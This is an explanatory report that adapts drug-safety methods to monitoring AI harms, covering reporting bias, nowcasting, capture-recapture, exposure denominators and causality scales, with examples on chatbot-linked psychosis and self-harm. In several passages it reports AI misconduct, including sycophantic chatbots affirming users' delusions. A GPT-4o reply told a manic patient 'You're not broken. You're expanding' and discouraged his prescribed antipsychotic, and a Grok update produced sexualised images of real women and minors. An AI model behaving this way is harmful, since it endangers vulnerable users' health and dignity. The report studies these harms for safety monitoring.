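In 1984 a researcher named Weber noticed that British reports of adverse reactions to seven anti-inflammatory painkillers peaked at the end of the drugs' second year on the market and then declined. One explanation is that doctors stop reporting mild reactions once a drug is familiar. If this *Weber effect* were universal, any new product would look dangerous compared with an old one.

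Later studies have mostly failed to find Weber's second-year peak in reports. *Relevance of the Weber effect in contemporary pharmacovigilance of oncology drugs* (Arora, Jalali and Vohora, 2017) examined 50,630 reports about 15 drugs used in cancer care, and none of the drugs followed Weber's pattern. Reports about four of them rose every year for five years, and reports about two others were lowest in the second year. More recently, *Diverging Safety Signals* found a second-year peak for one of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited muscle disease.

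An early peak can also be real. *Effectiveness of drug safety measures* used data from a programme meant to follow every patient who took iguratimod, an arthritis drug, so it didn't depend on who chose to report. Side effects were still most frequent just after launch and became less frequent after the manufacturer issued precautions. Dismissing the peak as an effect of novelty would have meant missing both the problem and the evidence that the precautions helped.

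AI models rarely stay current for two years, so any novelty peak in reporting would probably last days or weeks. Comparing a model in its first month with one in its twelfth would be unfair to the newer model. Comparing the first 30 days of each is fairer, although early users may differ from one release to the next.

Reports also arrive late. For driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database, Abraham and colleagues fitted a curve to the delays between event and report, with a median of about 17 days. The mean delay was 170 days because a small number of reports came very late. Because of this delay, the most recent month in any chart of incidents will nearly always look too low, which a team could mistake for an improvement.

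### Country, language and false reports

Reporting habits differ between countries and can change quickly within one. In Ghana, reports of adverse drug reactions rose from 13 to 126 per million people between 2012 and 2018, according to *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023). Medicines are very unlikely to have become nearly ten times as dangerous in six years, so much of the rise probably came from changes in reporting.

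The early complaints about Sydney came from India, but they were in English and on Microsoft's own forum. The same complaints in Tamil, in a private messaging group, might never have surfaced. A team that searches only in English should describe its results as English-language reports and treat the lack of reports in other languages as missing data. When it adds a language, it should keep a separate count for the original ones, because the wider search will raise the total even if the harm has not become more common.

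Drug safety offers less guidance on deliberate false reports. Arora and colleagues note that manufacturers send most of the reports in the FDA's database because regulations require them to, and a company has little reason to invent problems with its own product. Anyone can report an AI harm, and someone who fakes a screenshot can attract a large audience. A rival company's supporters could also use a language model to write hundreds of different complaints in an afternoon.

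False reports usually inflate a count, but large numbers of them can also make real ones harder to find. Warning signs include a burst of reports from new accounts, or stories that share unusual details but come with no transcript. These signs don't prove that a report is false. Real victims, for example, may also open a new account to protect their privacy. A team can count doubtful reports separately and ask a random sample of the people who sent them for more evidence.

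### How early adopters change the picture

Most of this evidence concerns patients and doctors. Early adopters may be enthusiasts who dislike criticising a product they love, or experts who enjoy posting about its failures. Nobody has measured how reporting biases differ between these groups, but the likely effects are as follows:

| Source of bias | Enthusiasts reluctant to complain | Experts keen to post |
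|---|---|---|
| Under-reporting | Early counts are far too low, especially for emotional harms | Technical failures are well covered, personal ones are not |
| Publicity | Some close ranks, others report old cases all at once | One striking failure attracts many similar posts |
| New products | Early posts are mostly praise, so the first month looks safe | Complaints peak within days, as people test the limits |
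| Delay | Reports come months late, after disappointment or a crisis | Reports come within hours |
| Language and country | Harms in communities that the team can't read are missing | English-language technical forums are over-represented |
| Lawsuits | Few people sue until relatives step in | Few people sue, but their logs may help others who do |
| False reports | Fans may invent faults in a rival product | Some stage failures to gain followers |

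The mix of users also changes as a product spreads, which can change the share of harms that get reported. Suppose a harm affects 1% of users at every stage, so that 10,000 early users include 100 victims. There will be 20 reports if these users are experts and a fifth of the victims post, but only one if they are enthusiasts and 1% post.

If the product then reaches a million ordinary users and 0.5% of the victims post, the 10,000 cases produce 50 reports. Reports per user are now 40 times lower than among the experts and half as high as among the enthusiasts. The total number of reports is still higher than from either group, although the risk never changed.

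This is another reason to follow a fixed group of accounts and to look for signs that don't depend on people choosing to complain, such as requests for help recovering deleted files.

### The driverless-car comparison

Abraham and colleagues compared California's records of driverless-car collisions with 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated July 2014 to February 2025. The state's records come close to a full count because companies that test these cars there must report each collision within ten days and disclose their mileage, and they face penalties if they don't.

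The collision records contain 793 reports. Even if all 75 press incidents had been California collisions, the press would have covered fewer than one in ten. Many collisions are minor, so this isn't necessarily a failure of journalism. A more serious problem for monitoring is that the monthly counts of press incidents and collision reports didn't rise and fall together. From January 2019 to February 2025, their correlation was 0.123, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. If the relationship were real, it would explain only about 1.5% of the variation.

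Late reporting doesn't account for the mismatch. When Abraham and colleagues shifted one series by up to six months in either direction, the best correlation (0.199, with the press two months behind) was still not statistically significant.

They also sorted each month of both series into one of six phases, ranging from no known incidents to rare and under control. The two series agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.062. Agreement was low partly because the press series had no incidents in 46 months, which put those months in a phase that the collision series never entered. Agreement in the remaining 39 months was better but still poor, at about 13 months compared with about 8 expected by chance.

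Three shifts in the collision count did not appear in the press series. The first, in April 2020, was probably due to pandemic changes to testing. The others came in December 2021 and in August 2023, shortly before Cruise suspended operations.

The mileage records cover 23.4 million miles between December 2020 and November 2024, and the database has 39 incidents from that period, or 1.67 per million miles. The rate appeared to fall while the raw count stayed flat, and Abraham and colleagues suggest that the incidents reflect more driving rather than increasing danger. But the fall in the rate could easily be due to chance (p = 0.274).

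Flaws in the comparison probably make the press data look worse than they are. Besides the accidents outside California, the 75 incidents include Teslas under human supervision and a case in which the navigation app Waze directed drivers towards wildfires. None of these would appear in the state's collision records. Abraham and colleagues also give the overlap as 85 months, but the dates they state span only 74, so the exact figures need checking. A fairer test would keep only press incidents that California required companies to report, then look up each one in the state's records. This would show which kinds of collision reach the press and how quickly.

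### Whether experts can see what the statistics miss

In a summary of the same work, Abraham and colleagues claim that an expert reading the press reports can find the boundaries that the statistics miss. As an illustration, they removed the Tesla cases, focused on California and read the remaining reports. They identified three turning points: the first incident involving the driverless-car company Waymo in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022, and its departure after an accident in October 2023.

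The people who did this illustrative exercise already knew the answers, because they had analysed the state's records for the same paper and Cruise's suspension was well known. They deliberately left company safety reports out of the exercise, but that could not remove what they already knew. No independent panel repeated the reading.

The dates are also weaker evidence than they seem. The February 2016 date falls before the collision comparison begins, so nobody can check it. October 2023 is within three months of a shift in the collision records, but June 2022 is not. The five shifts are spread out enough that a date chosen at random would fall within three months of one about 47% of the time, so one match out of two is about what chance would produce.

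This way of reading incidents also assumes that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that changes in incidents mostly reflect changes in driving. That may be reasonable for driverless cars, but an expert who starts from this assumption can't discover that a software update has made the cars worse, which is the sort of change early detection is meant to catch. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they identified changes in deployment, not in the underlying risk.

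Having experts read the press reports may still be valuable. A person would know that the burst of stories about Cruise in late 2023 coincided with fewer Cruise cars on the road, which can't be inferred from the number of stories alone. To test this, researchers could give press reports from an unfamiliar industry to several experts who had not seen the official records. Each expert would mark the turning points independently, and the researchers would compare their scores with those of the statistical method and of random dates.

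### Estimating reports that have not arrived yet

*Nowcasting* corrects the latest counts for reports that have not yet arrived. Suppose that, in the past, 40% of reports about a harm arrived in the same month as the event. If eight reports of this month's events have arrived, the estimated final count is 8/0.4 = 20. With only eight reports, chance alone gives a 95% range of about 9 to 39 for the expected final count.

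The method assumes that reporting delays haven't changed. If a news story has made people report faster, so that 80% of reports now arrive in the first month, then eight reports in that month imply a total of 10. A team still using the old delays will estimate a higher total and see a surge that didn't happen. The team also has to learn the usual delays from old cases, because all the reports it has received so far about last month's harms arrived within a month or so. Recent data alone would make reporting look almost immediate.

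For driverless cars, Abraham and colleagues corrected incident counts for reporting delays only in the latest six months, although by their own fitted curve about 18% of reports take longer than that. For deepfakes, they multiplied the latest month's count by up to five, even though the usual delay was a day. With a multiplier of five, one extra news story adds five incidents to the estimate, so a team should publish the uncorrected count beside the corrected one.

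Nowcasting is least useful for a new harm, because nobody yet knows its usual reporting delay. In early 2025, a team would have had no records showing how long families take to report a chatbot-related delusion. Nowcasting also estimates only reports that will eventually arrive, so it misses cases that nobody ever reports.

### Separating harm from publicity

Another correction adds a measure of public attention, such as the number of news stories or Google searches, to the statistical model. The model estimates how many extra reports usually accompany extra attention and removes them. In the deepfake series, a rise of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 1.88 times as many incidents, but the estimate was uncertain (p = 0.121). The data were compatible with a range from a slight decrease to a fourfold increase.

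The correction's main assumption is that attention causes reports, but a harm may cause both attention and reports. From late December 2025, an update to Grok, xAI's chatbot, let people make sexualised images of real women and minors. Booth cites an estimate of 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Searches and news stories would naturally rise after such an update. A model that attributed the extra reports to publicity would leave much of the harm out of its estimate.

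Using last week's news to predict this week's reports helps a little in separating the effect of publicity from a real increase, but last week's news may also have been about a real increase. It is simpler to check when the reported events happened. If a story appears on 1 June and most of the new reports describe events from the previous winter, publicity has uncovered old cases. The increase may be real if the events cluster in late May.

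It can also help to track a *control topic*, a harm that should attract similar reporting habits but isn't expected to increase. *The role of media and the Internet on vaccine adverse event reporting* (2014) compared reports about Gardasil, a vaccine against a sexually transmitted virus, with reports about the meningitis vaccine Menactra. Doctors gave both to similar age groups and regulators had approved them at about the same time, but the public argument over Gardasil was much more heated (Dawson, 2013).

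Suppose reports of chatbot-related delusions rise from 10 to 40 a month after a documentary about AI, while reports of chatbots giving wrong tax advice rise from 100 to 200. If the documentary doubled people's willingness to report any problem with chatbots, dividing by the rise in tax reports corrects for this and leaves a twofold rise in delusion reports. This assumes that the documentary affected both topics equally. If it was specifically about delusions, it probably prompted more reports of those, and the remaining rise could still be due to publicity. If chatbots' tax advice was also getting worse, the correction would remove too much.

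*Bad news* (Faasse, Porsius and colleagues, 2017) concluded that some reported reactions to Gardasil came from news coverage and internet searches, not from the vaccine. A report that follows publicity may still be valid. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre's *Media coverage of HPV vaccine increased reports of adverse events* called it "a good thing" when media reminders prompt people to report. A team can use such reports to understand a harm but leave them out when estimating its trend.

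### Estimating the cases that nobody reported

*Capture-recapture* uses the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many cases are missing from both. Biologists developed it to count animals by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If one list has *n*₁ cases, the other has *n*₂, and *m* cases appear on both, the estimated total is:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

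Suppose a support group knows of 60 people in a city who developed chatbot-related delusions, and the city's psychiatric clinics know of 40. Twelve people are on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 40/12 = 200. The two lists contain 88 different people, so about 112 are on neither.

The support group's list includes 12 of the clinics' 40 patients, or 30%. If it also includes 30% of everyone affected, its 60 people imply a total of 200. This holds only if being on one list doesn't make a person more or less likely to be on the other. The estimate will be too low if clinics refer patients to the support group, because referrals increase the overlap, and too high if people tend to choose either a clinic or a support group.

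The lists must also draw from the same population over the same period, and the team must correctly match people who appear on both. If privacy rules cause the team to miss three of the 12 matches, the estimate rises from 200 to 267. Matching may be the hardest part when reports are confidential.

The formula does not work well for the two best-known AI incident collections, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) explain in *From Incidents to Insights* that both rely primarily on news and trade media. An incident that no journalist covers has almost no chance of entering either.

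Imagine 1,000 real incidents, of which the press covers 100. Each of the two databases independently picks up 60 of those 100, so about 36 appear in both. The formula gives 60 × 60/36 = 100, which is the number of incidents in the press and leaves out the other 900. If the editors also find incidents by reading each other's databases, the overlap will grow and the estimate will fall below 100. A large overlap might therefore mean only that the editors read the same newspapers, not that the collections are nearly complete.

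## Finding the denominator and projecting to wider use

Even a complete list of cases would not show how dangerous a chatbot is, because the number of cases also depends on how many people use it. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls this the field's most important unsolved measurement problem.

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at a medical centre in Tennessee and found 28 whose notes described chatbot use that made their psychosis worse. For 24 of the 28, the notes dated from after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers note that this timing fits the model's known sycophancy, but their study could not establish cause.

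But the records run from December 2022 to April 2026, and over that time ChatGPT grew from almost no users to more than 900 million a week. Interpolating between published user numbers suggests that 85 to 90% of all ChatGPT use in that period came after GPT-4o's release. If the risk per week of use had stayed the same, 24 or 25 of the 28 cases would have come after the release. This assumes use in Tennessee grew roughly as it did worldwide. GPT-4o may well have been worse than earlier models, but the dates of these cases are not evidence of it.

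### Choosing what to count

Exposure can be measured in several units, and the choice can reverse a comparison. Suppose a companion app and a tutoring app each have a million users. People spend ten hours a month on the companion app and one hour on the tutoring app, and 100 companion users and 20 tutoring users are harmed in a month. The companion app is five times as dangerous per user, but the tutoring app is twice as dangerous per hour. A parent would probably want the rate per user, since a child is likely to use each app about as much as other people do. An engineer looking for a design fault might prefer the rate per hour.

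The best-known real figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how common three kinds of distress are on ChatGPT:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

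The shares of messages are lower than the shares of users because someone in a crisis also asks about other things, such as recipes and homework. Suicidal planning and emotional attachment are equally common among users but not among messages, partly because the suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

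Surveys use another unit, the person. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* cites a survey in which 24% of US adults said they had used chatbots for mental health, and an Anthropic estimate that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are for purposes such as emotional support, advice or companionship. These figures could both be right even if everyone used the same chatbot. Someone who had one conversation about anxiety and 200 about spreadsheets would count fully in the survey figure but hardly at all in the share of conversations.

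The denominator should usually be the unit in which the risk builds up. For delusions, that might be hours of use per person. For dangerous medical advice, it would be medical questions, and for deleted files, tasks in which an agent has permission to delete something.

The best unit for the denominator may not be recorded. For hospitals, Santoro suggests counting every output of an AI system, every decision in which a clinician responds to one, or every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. Counting outputs can add hundreds per hospital stay that no clinician sees, and counting encounters gives trivial uses the same weight as crucial ones. Decisions seem the best choice, but most electronic health records don't mark which decisions involved AI.

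### The self-harm estimate, step by step

Mengesha and colleagues rank the ways of estimating harm and exposure. The best is direct measurement, such as official crash records. If no direct measurement exists, an analyst combines several indirect sources, or asks experts for a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should give no estimate.

Their main example, the self-harm question they wrote in the SORT format, relies on indirect sources:

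1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025.
2. About 18% of them were in the United States. Dividing by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to AI platforms, which fell from about 75% to 60%, adds the users of other chatbots. This gives about 34 million weekly US users at the start of 2024 and 243 million at the end of 2025.
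3. Each week, 0.15% of these users have a conversation in which they seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. That adds up to about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
4. The chatbot responds badly in 60% of them until July 2025, in 20% in August and September, and in 8% from October. The result is about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

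Total harm therefore grew by about two-thirds, while harm per relevant conversation fell from 0.60 to 0.33, or to about 0.56 of its earlier level. (The paper prints this division upside down, as 3/1.7.)

An error in the number of users has little effect on the rate per conversation, because harmful conversations are calculated as a fraction of relevant ones. The fall in the rate depends almost entirely on the 60%, 20% and 8% in the last step. Those figures draw on OpenAI's tests with deliberately difficult conversations, and OpenAI warns that the error rates in these tests are not representative of ordinary use. If the true rates were a tenth as high throughout, there would have been 240,000 harmful conversations in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, and the trend would be the same.

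The trend would be wrong only if the test results overstated or understated how much the models had improved. OpenAI estimates that undesired replies about self-harm in real use fell by 65% between the August and October versions of GPT-5, close to the assumed fall of 60% (from 20% to 8%). The improvement since GPT-4o is less certain. Clinicians who compared answers to difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesired ones from the October version than from GPT-4o, whereas the assumed fall is 87% (from 60% to 8%).

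The estimate also depends on these assumptions:

- **OpenAI's figures apply to every chatbot.** This is probably the weakest assumption. Character.AI, which is popular with teenagers, had 45 million monthly users in 2025, and they may be more vulnerable than ChatGPT's users or get worse replies. As ChatGPT lost market share, the assumption had to cover a growing part of the total.
- **The 0.15% from October 2025 applies to both years.** People may have become more willing to discuss suicide with a chatbot over that time.
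- **Explicit signs of suicidal planning can stand in for seeking support.** Many people who seek support over self-harm never mention a plan, so the estimate may miss them.
- **Each user in this group has one relevant conversation a week.** Some will have several, and one long conversation may count in more than one week.
- **Few people use more than one chatbot.** The estimate of 243 million weekly users is almost as high as the number of American adults who use the internet at all, which the same paper puts at 249 million. It almost certainly counts many people twice.

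Double counting matters for the claim that total harm increased. Harm per conversation fell to 0.56 of its earlier level, so total harm rose only if relevant conversations grew by more than a factor of 1.8. The estimated factor was 3, which leaves some room for error.

### What the trajectory classes add

Mengesha and colleagues sort each harm into one of four trajectories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
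|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

A fifth label, Unclassifiable, is for harms whose direction is too uncertain to classify. For self-harm, the method gives Mitigating 58.6%, Unclassifiable 31.6% and Escalating 9.8%. These add up to 100%, so Concentrating and Receding get practically nothing.

The probabilities come from a simulation that allows each harm estimate to be off by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, with 95% confidence. The researchers describe these factors as rough. Repeating the calculation with them gives about an 84% chance that harm per conversation fell. The figure for Mitigating is lower, at 58.6%, because the method then moves weight to Unclassifiable in proportion to the doubt about each trend's direction. It therefore understates the researchers'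 own evidence that chatbots became safer per conversation.

None of the labels indicates how much harm there is. By this estimate, the total rose by 1.6 million conversations even though the label was "mitigating". Annual totals can also hide changes within a year. The same assumptions give about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024, roughly 150,000 in July 2025, and 29,000 in December 2025. The problem had therefore grown about fivefold and shrunk back before anyone could have compared the two years. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. For early detection, a rough monthly estimate would be more useful than a careful annual one.

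Intentional harms are harder to classify. For investment scams that use deepfakes, the researchers would need to know how many people were approached, but there is no public record of failed attempts. They could divide by the number of internet users instead, but that number has barely changed since 2023, so almost any rise in fraud would look like a rise in danger. They left these scams unclassified, along with AI-enabled attacks on banks and wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors.

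### How many users would have fallen ill anyway

When OpenAI published its mental health figures, ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) converts the percentages into about 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. These people were using ChatGPT while they were unwell, but it may not have made them unwell. Judging whether it did requires the background rate, which is how often the same illness would have occurred without the chatbot.

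*International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) combined studies of adults aged 18 to 64 and found 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people per year (95% confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7). At that rate, there would be about 213,000 new cases a year among 800 million people, or 4,100 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Some of those people would discuss their delusions with it, and their families would find the transcripts.

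Morrin and colleagues collected 102 reports of delusions among chatbot users, about one for every 2,000 new cases of psychosis expected among ChatGPT's users in a year. We can't tell from that count alone whether the reports are all background cases or a tiny fraction of a large real effect.

The 560,000 includes everyone who showed signs that week, however long they had been ill, while the 4,100 includes only new cases, so comparing them doesn't show that psychosis is more than 100 times as common as expected. In a stable population, the share of people who are ill at any time is roughly the rate of new cases multiplied by the average length of the illness. At 26.6 new cases per 100,000 a year, 0.07% of people would be ill at any time if the illness lasted 2.6 years on average. That average is plausible, because some psychotic disorders last for decades. But the 0.07% is weak evidence for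 or against an excess of psychosis among users, because not everyone who is ill shows it to a chatbot in a given week, and OpenAI's category also includes mania without psychosis.

The background rate is also too uncertain to reveal a moderate effect. If ChatGPT increased new cases of psychosis by 10%, it would cause about 21,000 extra cases a year. The confidence interval for the background runs from 176,000 to 254,000 cases, so the total with the extra cases would still fall within it. The interval also understates the uncertainty, because 140 of the 177 studies were done in Europe and only two in Africa, while ChatGPT has users almost everywhere.

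ChatGPT's users also differ from the general population. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites data showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice, and psychosis most often begins at these ages. The difference can be very large in a smaller group. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, surveyed 202 people with mental health concerns, and 51.5% of them had experienced suicidal thoughts in the past year. A forum of similar people would contain many alarming posts even if chatbots helped most of them.

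Percentages with different denominators can also match by accident. Bergson and colleagues write that their rate, 28 patients or 0.013% of the people in their records, "converges" with OpenAI's figures of 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. Danish researchers found 38 patients whom chatbot use appeared to have harmed, in a regional service that treated nearly 54,000 people over almost three years (a total given in PsyPost's *AI and mental health*), which is also 0.07%. These matches mean very little, because the hospital studies counted psychiatric patients whose notes linked a chatbot to harm, while OpenAI counted users with possible signs of illness, whatever the cause.

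### Why most alarms about rare conditions are false

OpenAI's figures come from software that looks for signs of distress, and such software makes mistakes. Suppose a detector has 90% *sensitivity*, meaning it flags 90% of users who show signs of psychosis or mania, and 99% *specificity*, meaning it leaves 99% of other users unflagged. If 0.07% of a million users show signs, the detector flags 630 of those 700 people. It also flags 1% of the other 999,300, or 9,993 people. Only 630 of its 10,623 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of about 6%.

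This detector would flag about 8.5 million people a week if it were applied to 800 million users. Checking each person for two minutes would take about 7,000 full-time staff. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to review.

Improving specificity helps far more than improving sensitivity. Raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% would increase the share of alarms that are correct from 5.9% to about 39%, while perfect sensitivity alone would increase it only to 6.5%. Looking in a group where the condition is more common also helps. If it were 20 times as common among a forum's members, about 56% of the original detector's alarms there would be correct.

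False alarms also distort estimates of how common a condition is. The detector flags 1.06% of users, about 15 times the true share. Someone who knows its error rates can correct for this:

True share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Here the corrected estimate is (1.062% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.07%. But if the false-alarm rate is really 1.1% and the analyst believes it is 1%, the detector flags 1.162% of users and the corrected estimate is 0.18%, more than double. OpenAI doesn't give the sensitivity or specificity of its detector.

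### From early adopters to the wider public

Once a team knows the rate of a harm in a small group, it will want to estimate how many people the harm might affect if the product spreads. Suppose 50,000 early adopters use a new chatbot, and 80% of them are heavy users. Over a year, 10 in every 10,000 heavy users and 1 in every 10,000 light users are harmed, for a total of 41 cases. The overall rate is 8.2 per 10,000, which would mean 82,000 cases among 100 million people.

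But the public may use the chatbot much less. If only 5% of the 100 million are heavy users, the projection changes:

| Group | Cases per 10,000 | Early adopters | Their cases | Wider public | Projected cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 10 | 40,000 | 40 | 5 million | 5,000 |
| Light users | 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 95 million | 9,500 |
| Total | | 50,000 | 41 | 100 million | 14,500 |

Epidemiologists call this *direct standardisation*. It multiplies the rate in each subgroup by that subgroup's future size, then adds up the results. Here it reduces the projection by more than 80%. It also shows that most of the projected cases would be light users, although nearly all the early cases were heavy users.

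The projection of 14,500 is much less certain than it looks, because the light users' rate rests on one case. Allowing only for chance, the 95% range for the expected number of such cases is about 0.03 to 5.6, so the light users' share of the projection could be anywhere from about 240 to 53,000. The heavy users' share has a much narrower range, from about 3,600 to 6,800, because it rests on 40 cases. Heavy users also contribute less to the total, so following another 40,000 of them would hardly improve the projection. Adding 90,000 light users would bring the expected number of cases among light users to ten.

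Even with perfect rates, the projection holds only if nothing else changes, and three things probably will:

- **Safeguards.** The October 2025 update to ChatGPT reduced undesired replies in several areas of mental health by an estimated 65 to 80%. If a similar update reduced harm by 65%, the projection would fall from 14,500 to about 5,100. But fewer bad replies may not mean proportionally fewer people harmed, especially if the remaining bad replies go to the people most at risk.
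- **New versions.** The public may not get the same product. A study described by The Washington Times (2026) found that ChatGPT's free version was the most likely to affirm the statements of someone with psychosis. In December 2026 ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom a little over 100 million paid, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Early adopters who pay for the best model could therefore have a lower risk than the people who follow them.
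- **Different people.** If light users among the public were twice as vulnerable as light users among the early adopters, their 9,500 cases would become 19,000 and the total would be 24,000. Later users may also be younger, or less able to recognise a bad answer.

A team can standardise for age and vulnerability as well as use, but it soon runs out of data. Five age groups, three levels of use and two levels of vulnerability make 30 subgroups, and 41 cases are too few to estimate a reliable rate for each. It is usually better to standardise for the one or two differences that matter most and publish the projection under several assumptions about the rest. In this example, a fair summary would be that thousands of people, and possibly tens of thousands, could come to harm.

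Conventional studies of psychosis have much better denominators. *Treated Incidence of Psychotic Disorders in the Multinational EU-GEI Study*, which covered 17 areas in six countries, took its population figures from official statistics. There is no census of chatbot users, and OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use only in October 2026 (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). A developer could supply much of the missing data, without releasing any conversations, by publishing a monthly table of users by age group, hours of use and model version. It could round the smallest numbers to protect privacy.

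## Judging whether the AI system caused the harm

A rate of illness well above the background rate would suggest that a chatbot is harming people, but a team with only a handful of reports can rarely calculate one. It has to read each case and ask whether the person would have fallen ill anyway. Drug safety researchers use separate methods for single cases and for groups of similar cases.

### Judging a single case

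The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) worked with national drug agencies to develop a widely used system for assessing single cases. An assessor asks whether the event followed the drug at a reasonable interval and whether anything else could explain it. The assessor also asks what happened when the patient stopped the drug (*dechallenge*) and what happened if they took it again (*rechallenge*).

| Category | Timing | Other explanations | After stopping |
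|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | None | Plausible improvement, and a return on restarting if the case isn't already convincing |
| Probable | Reasonable | Unlikely | Reasonable improvement |
| Possible | Reasonable | Another fits equally well | Unknown or unclear |
| Unlikely | Improbable | Another fits better | Not needed |

Two more categories cover reports that need more information and reports that nobody can assess. A rating of "certain" also requires a specific, objective disorder or a recognised drug effect. Delusions can arise in many illnesses, so a chatbot-related delusion could hardly ever qualify.

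The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, assigns points to the answers to similar questions. LiverTox, a US government reference on liver damage from drugs, lists the scoring rules. A case gains 2 points if the event came after the drug was given, 1 if it improved when the drug was stopped, 2 if it returned when the drug was restarted, and 2 if the assessor has ruled out other causes. It loses a point if the event came before the drug, if restarting the drug had no effect, or if something else could have caused the event on its own. Six further questions, on matters such as dose and objective evidence, add at most a point each. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

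Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. She had barely slept, was taking a prescription stimulant, and had spent long nights talking to GPT-4o, which told her she wasn't crazy. On the scale, this case scores two points because the delusion followed these conversations and one point because hospital staff observed it. The delusion faded after she took antipsychotic medication, so the improvement scores no points. It returned three months later during more heavy chatbot use, but she had by then stopped the medication and restarted the stimulant, so the recurrence scores no points either.

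The total then depends on whether the stimulant and the lost sleep could have caused the psychosis on their own. If so, the case loses a point and scores 2, or "possible". But under LiverTox's instructions, "a risk or susceptibility factor is not an alternative cause". An assessor who treated both as risk factors, and had ruled out all other causes, would add 2 points, for a total of 5, or "probable". Stimulants can cause psychosis by themselves, so "possible" seems the fairer result.

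Assessors often disagree about whether a drug caused an injury. LiverTox cites a study in which two reviewers applied the Naranjo scale to 225 suspected liver injuries and agreed on only 45%, with a kappa of 0.17. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* notes that a 2008 review found 34 methods for judging whether a drug caused a reaction, and that experts have not agreed on which is best. UMC says that none gives a reliable probability. The methods are still useful because they make assessors write down their assumptions about timing and other causes.

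### Judging a group of cases

UMC's *Clinical assessment* recommends assessing several reports of the same event with the nine considerations that the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed in 1965. Investigators ask whether the exposure came before the harm, how strong the association is, and whether different researchers have found it. They check whether more exposure brings more harm, whether the harm is specific to that exposure, and whether reducing the exposure reduces the harm. They also ask whether the mechanism is plausible, whether a causal link fits other knowledge, and whether anything similar has caused similar harm.

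Hill did not mean these as rules. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* quotes him giving weight to "similar results reached in quite different ways". So one report, one hospital study and one laboratory test that agree are stronger evidence than five reports from families who all read the same newspaper story.

It helps to apply the list to each rival explanation as well as to the suspected cause. *Acute hepatitis of unknown aetiology in children* did this by weighing the evidence for and against three viruses as causes of unexplained liver disease in children. For delusions, rival explanations would include drugs, lost sleep and an illness that was already developing.

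### What changes when the suspect is a chatbot

| Test | What is easier than with a drug | What is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Messages have dates and times | The log may not show when sleep or behaviour first changed |
| Dose | Software can count messages and hours | Nobody knows which measure matters |
| Other causes | The user may mention drugs, stress or insomnia in the chat | People who are becoming ill may seek out chatbots |
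| Stopping | The log shows when use stopped | Families often remove the chatbot and call a doctor in the same week |
| Restarting | An investigator can rerun the same model without involving the patient | The company may have retired that version |

An investigator can rerun the model on the conversation up to a crucial message and collect 50 new replies, a test with no close equivalent in drug safety. If 45 of them endorse the user's delusion, the original reply was typical of that model. If only one does, the original reply was unusual, though at ChatGPT's scale many other users will have received one like it.

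But a rerun tests the model's behaviour, not its effect on the person. It is reliable for only one reply at a time, because the user might have responded differently to another reply. The investigator also needs the model's full input, including stored memories and hidden instructions. After a company retires a version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in ChatGPT, only the company may be able to run the test.

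### What the published cases can show

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a patient in his thirties whose chat transcript was available. He took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a party, then slept about five hours in six nights and talked intensively with GPT-4o. When he asked about mania, it replied, "You're not broken. You're expanding". It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed.

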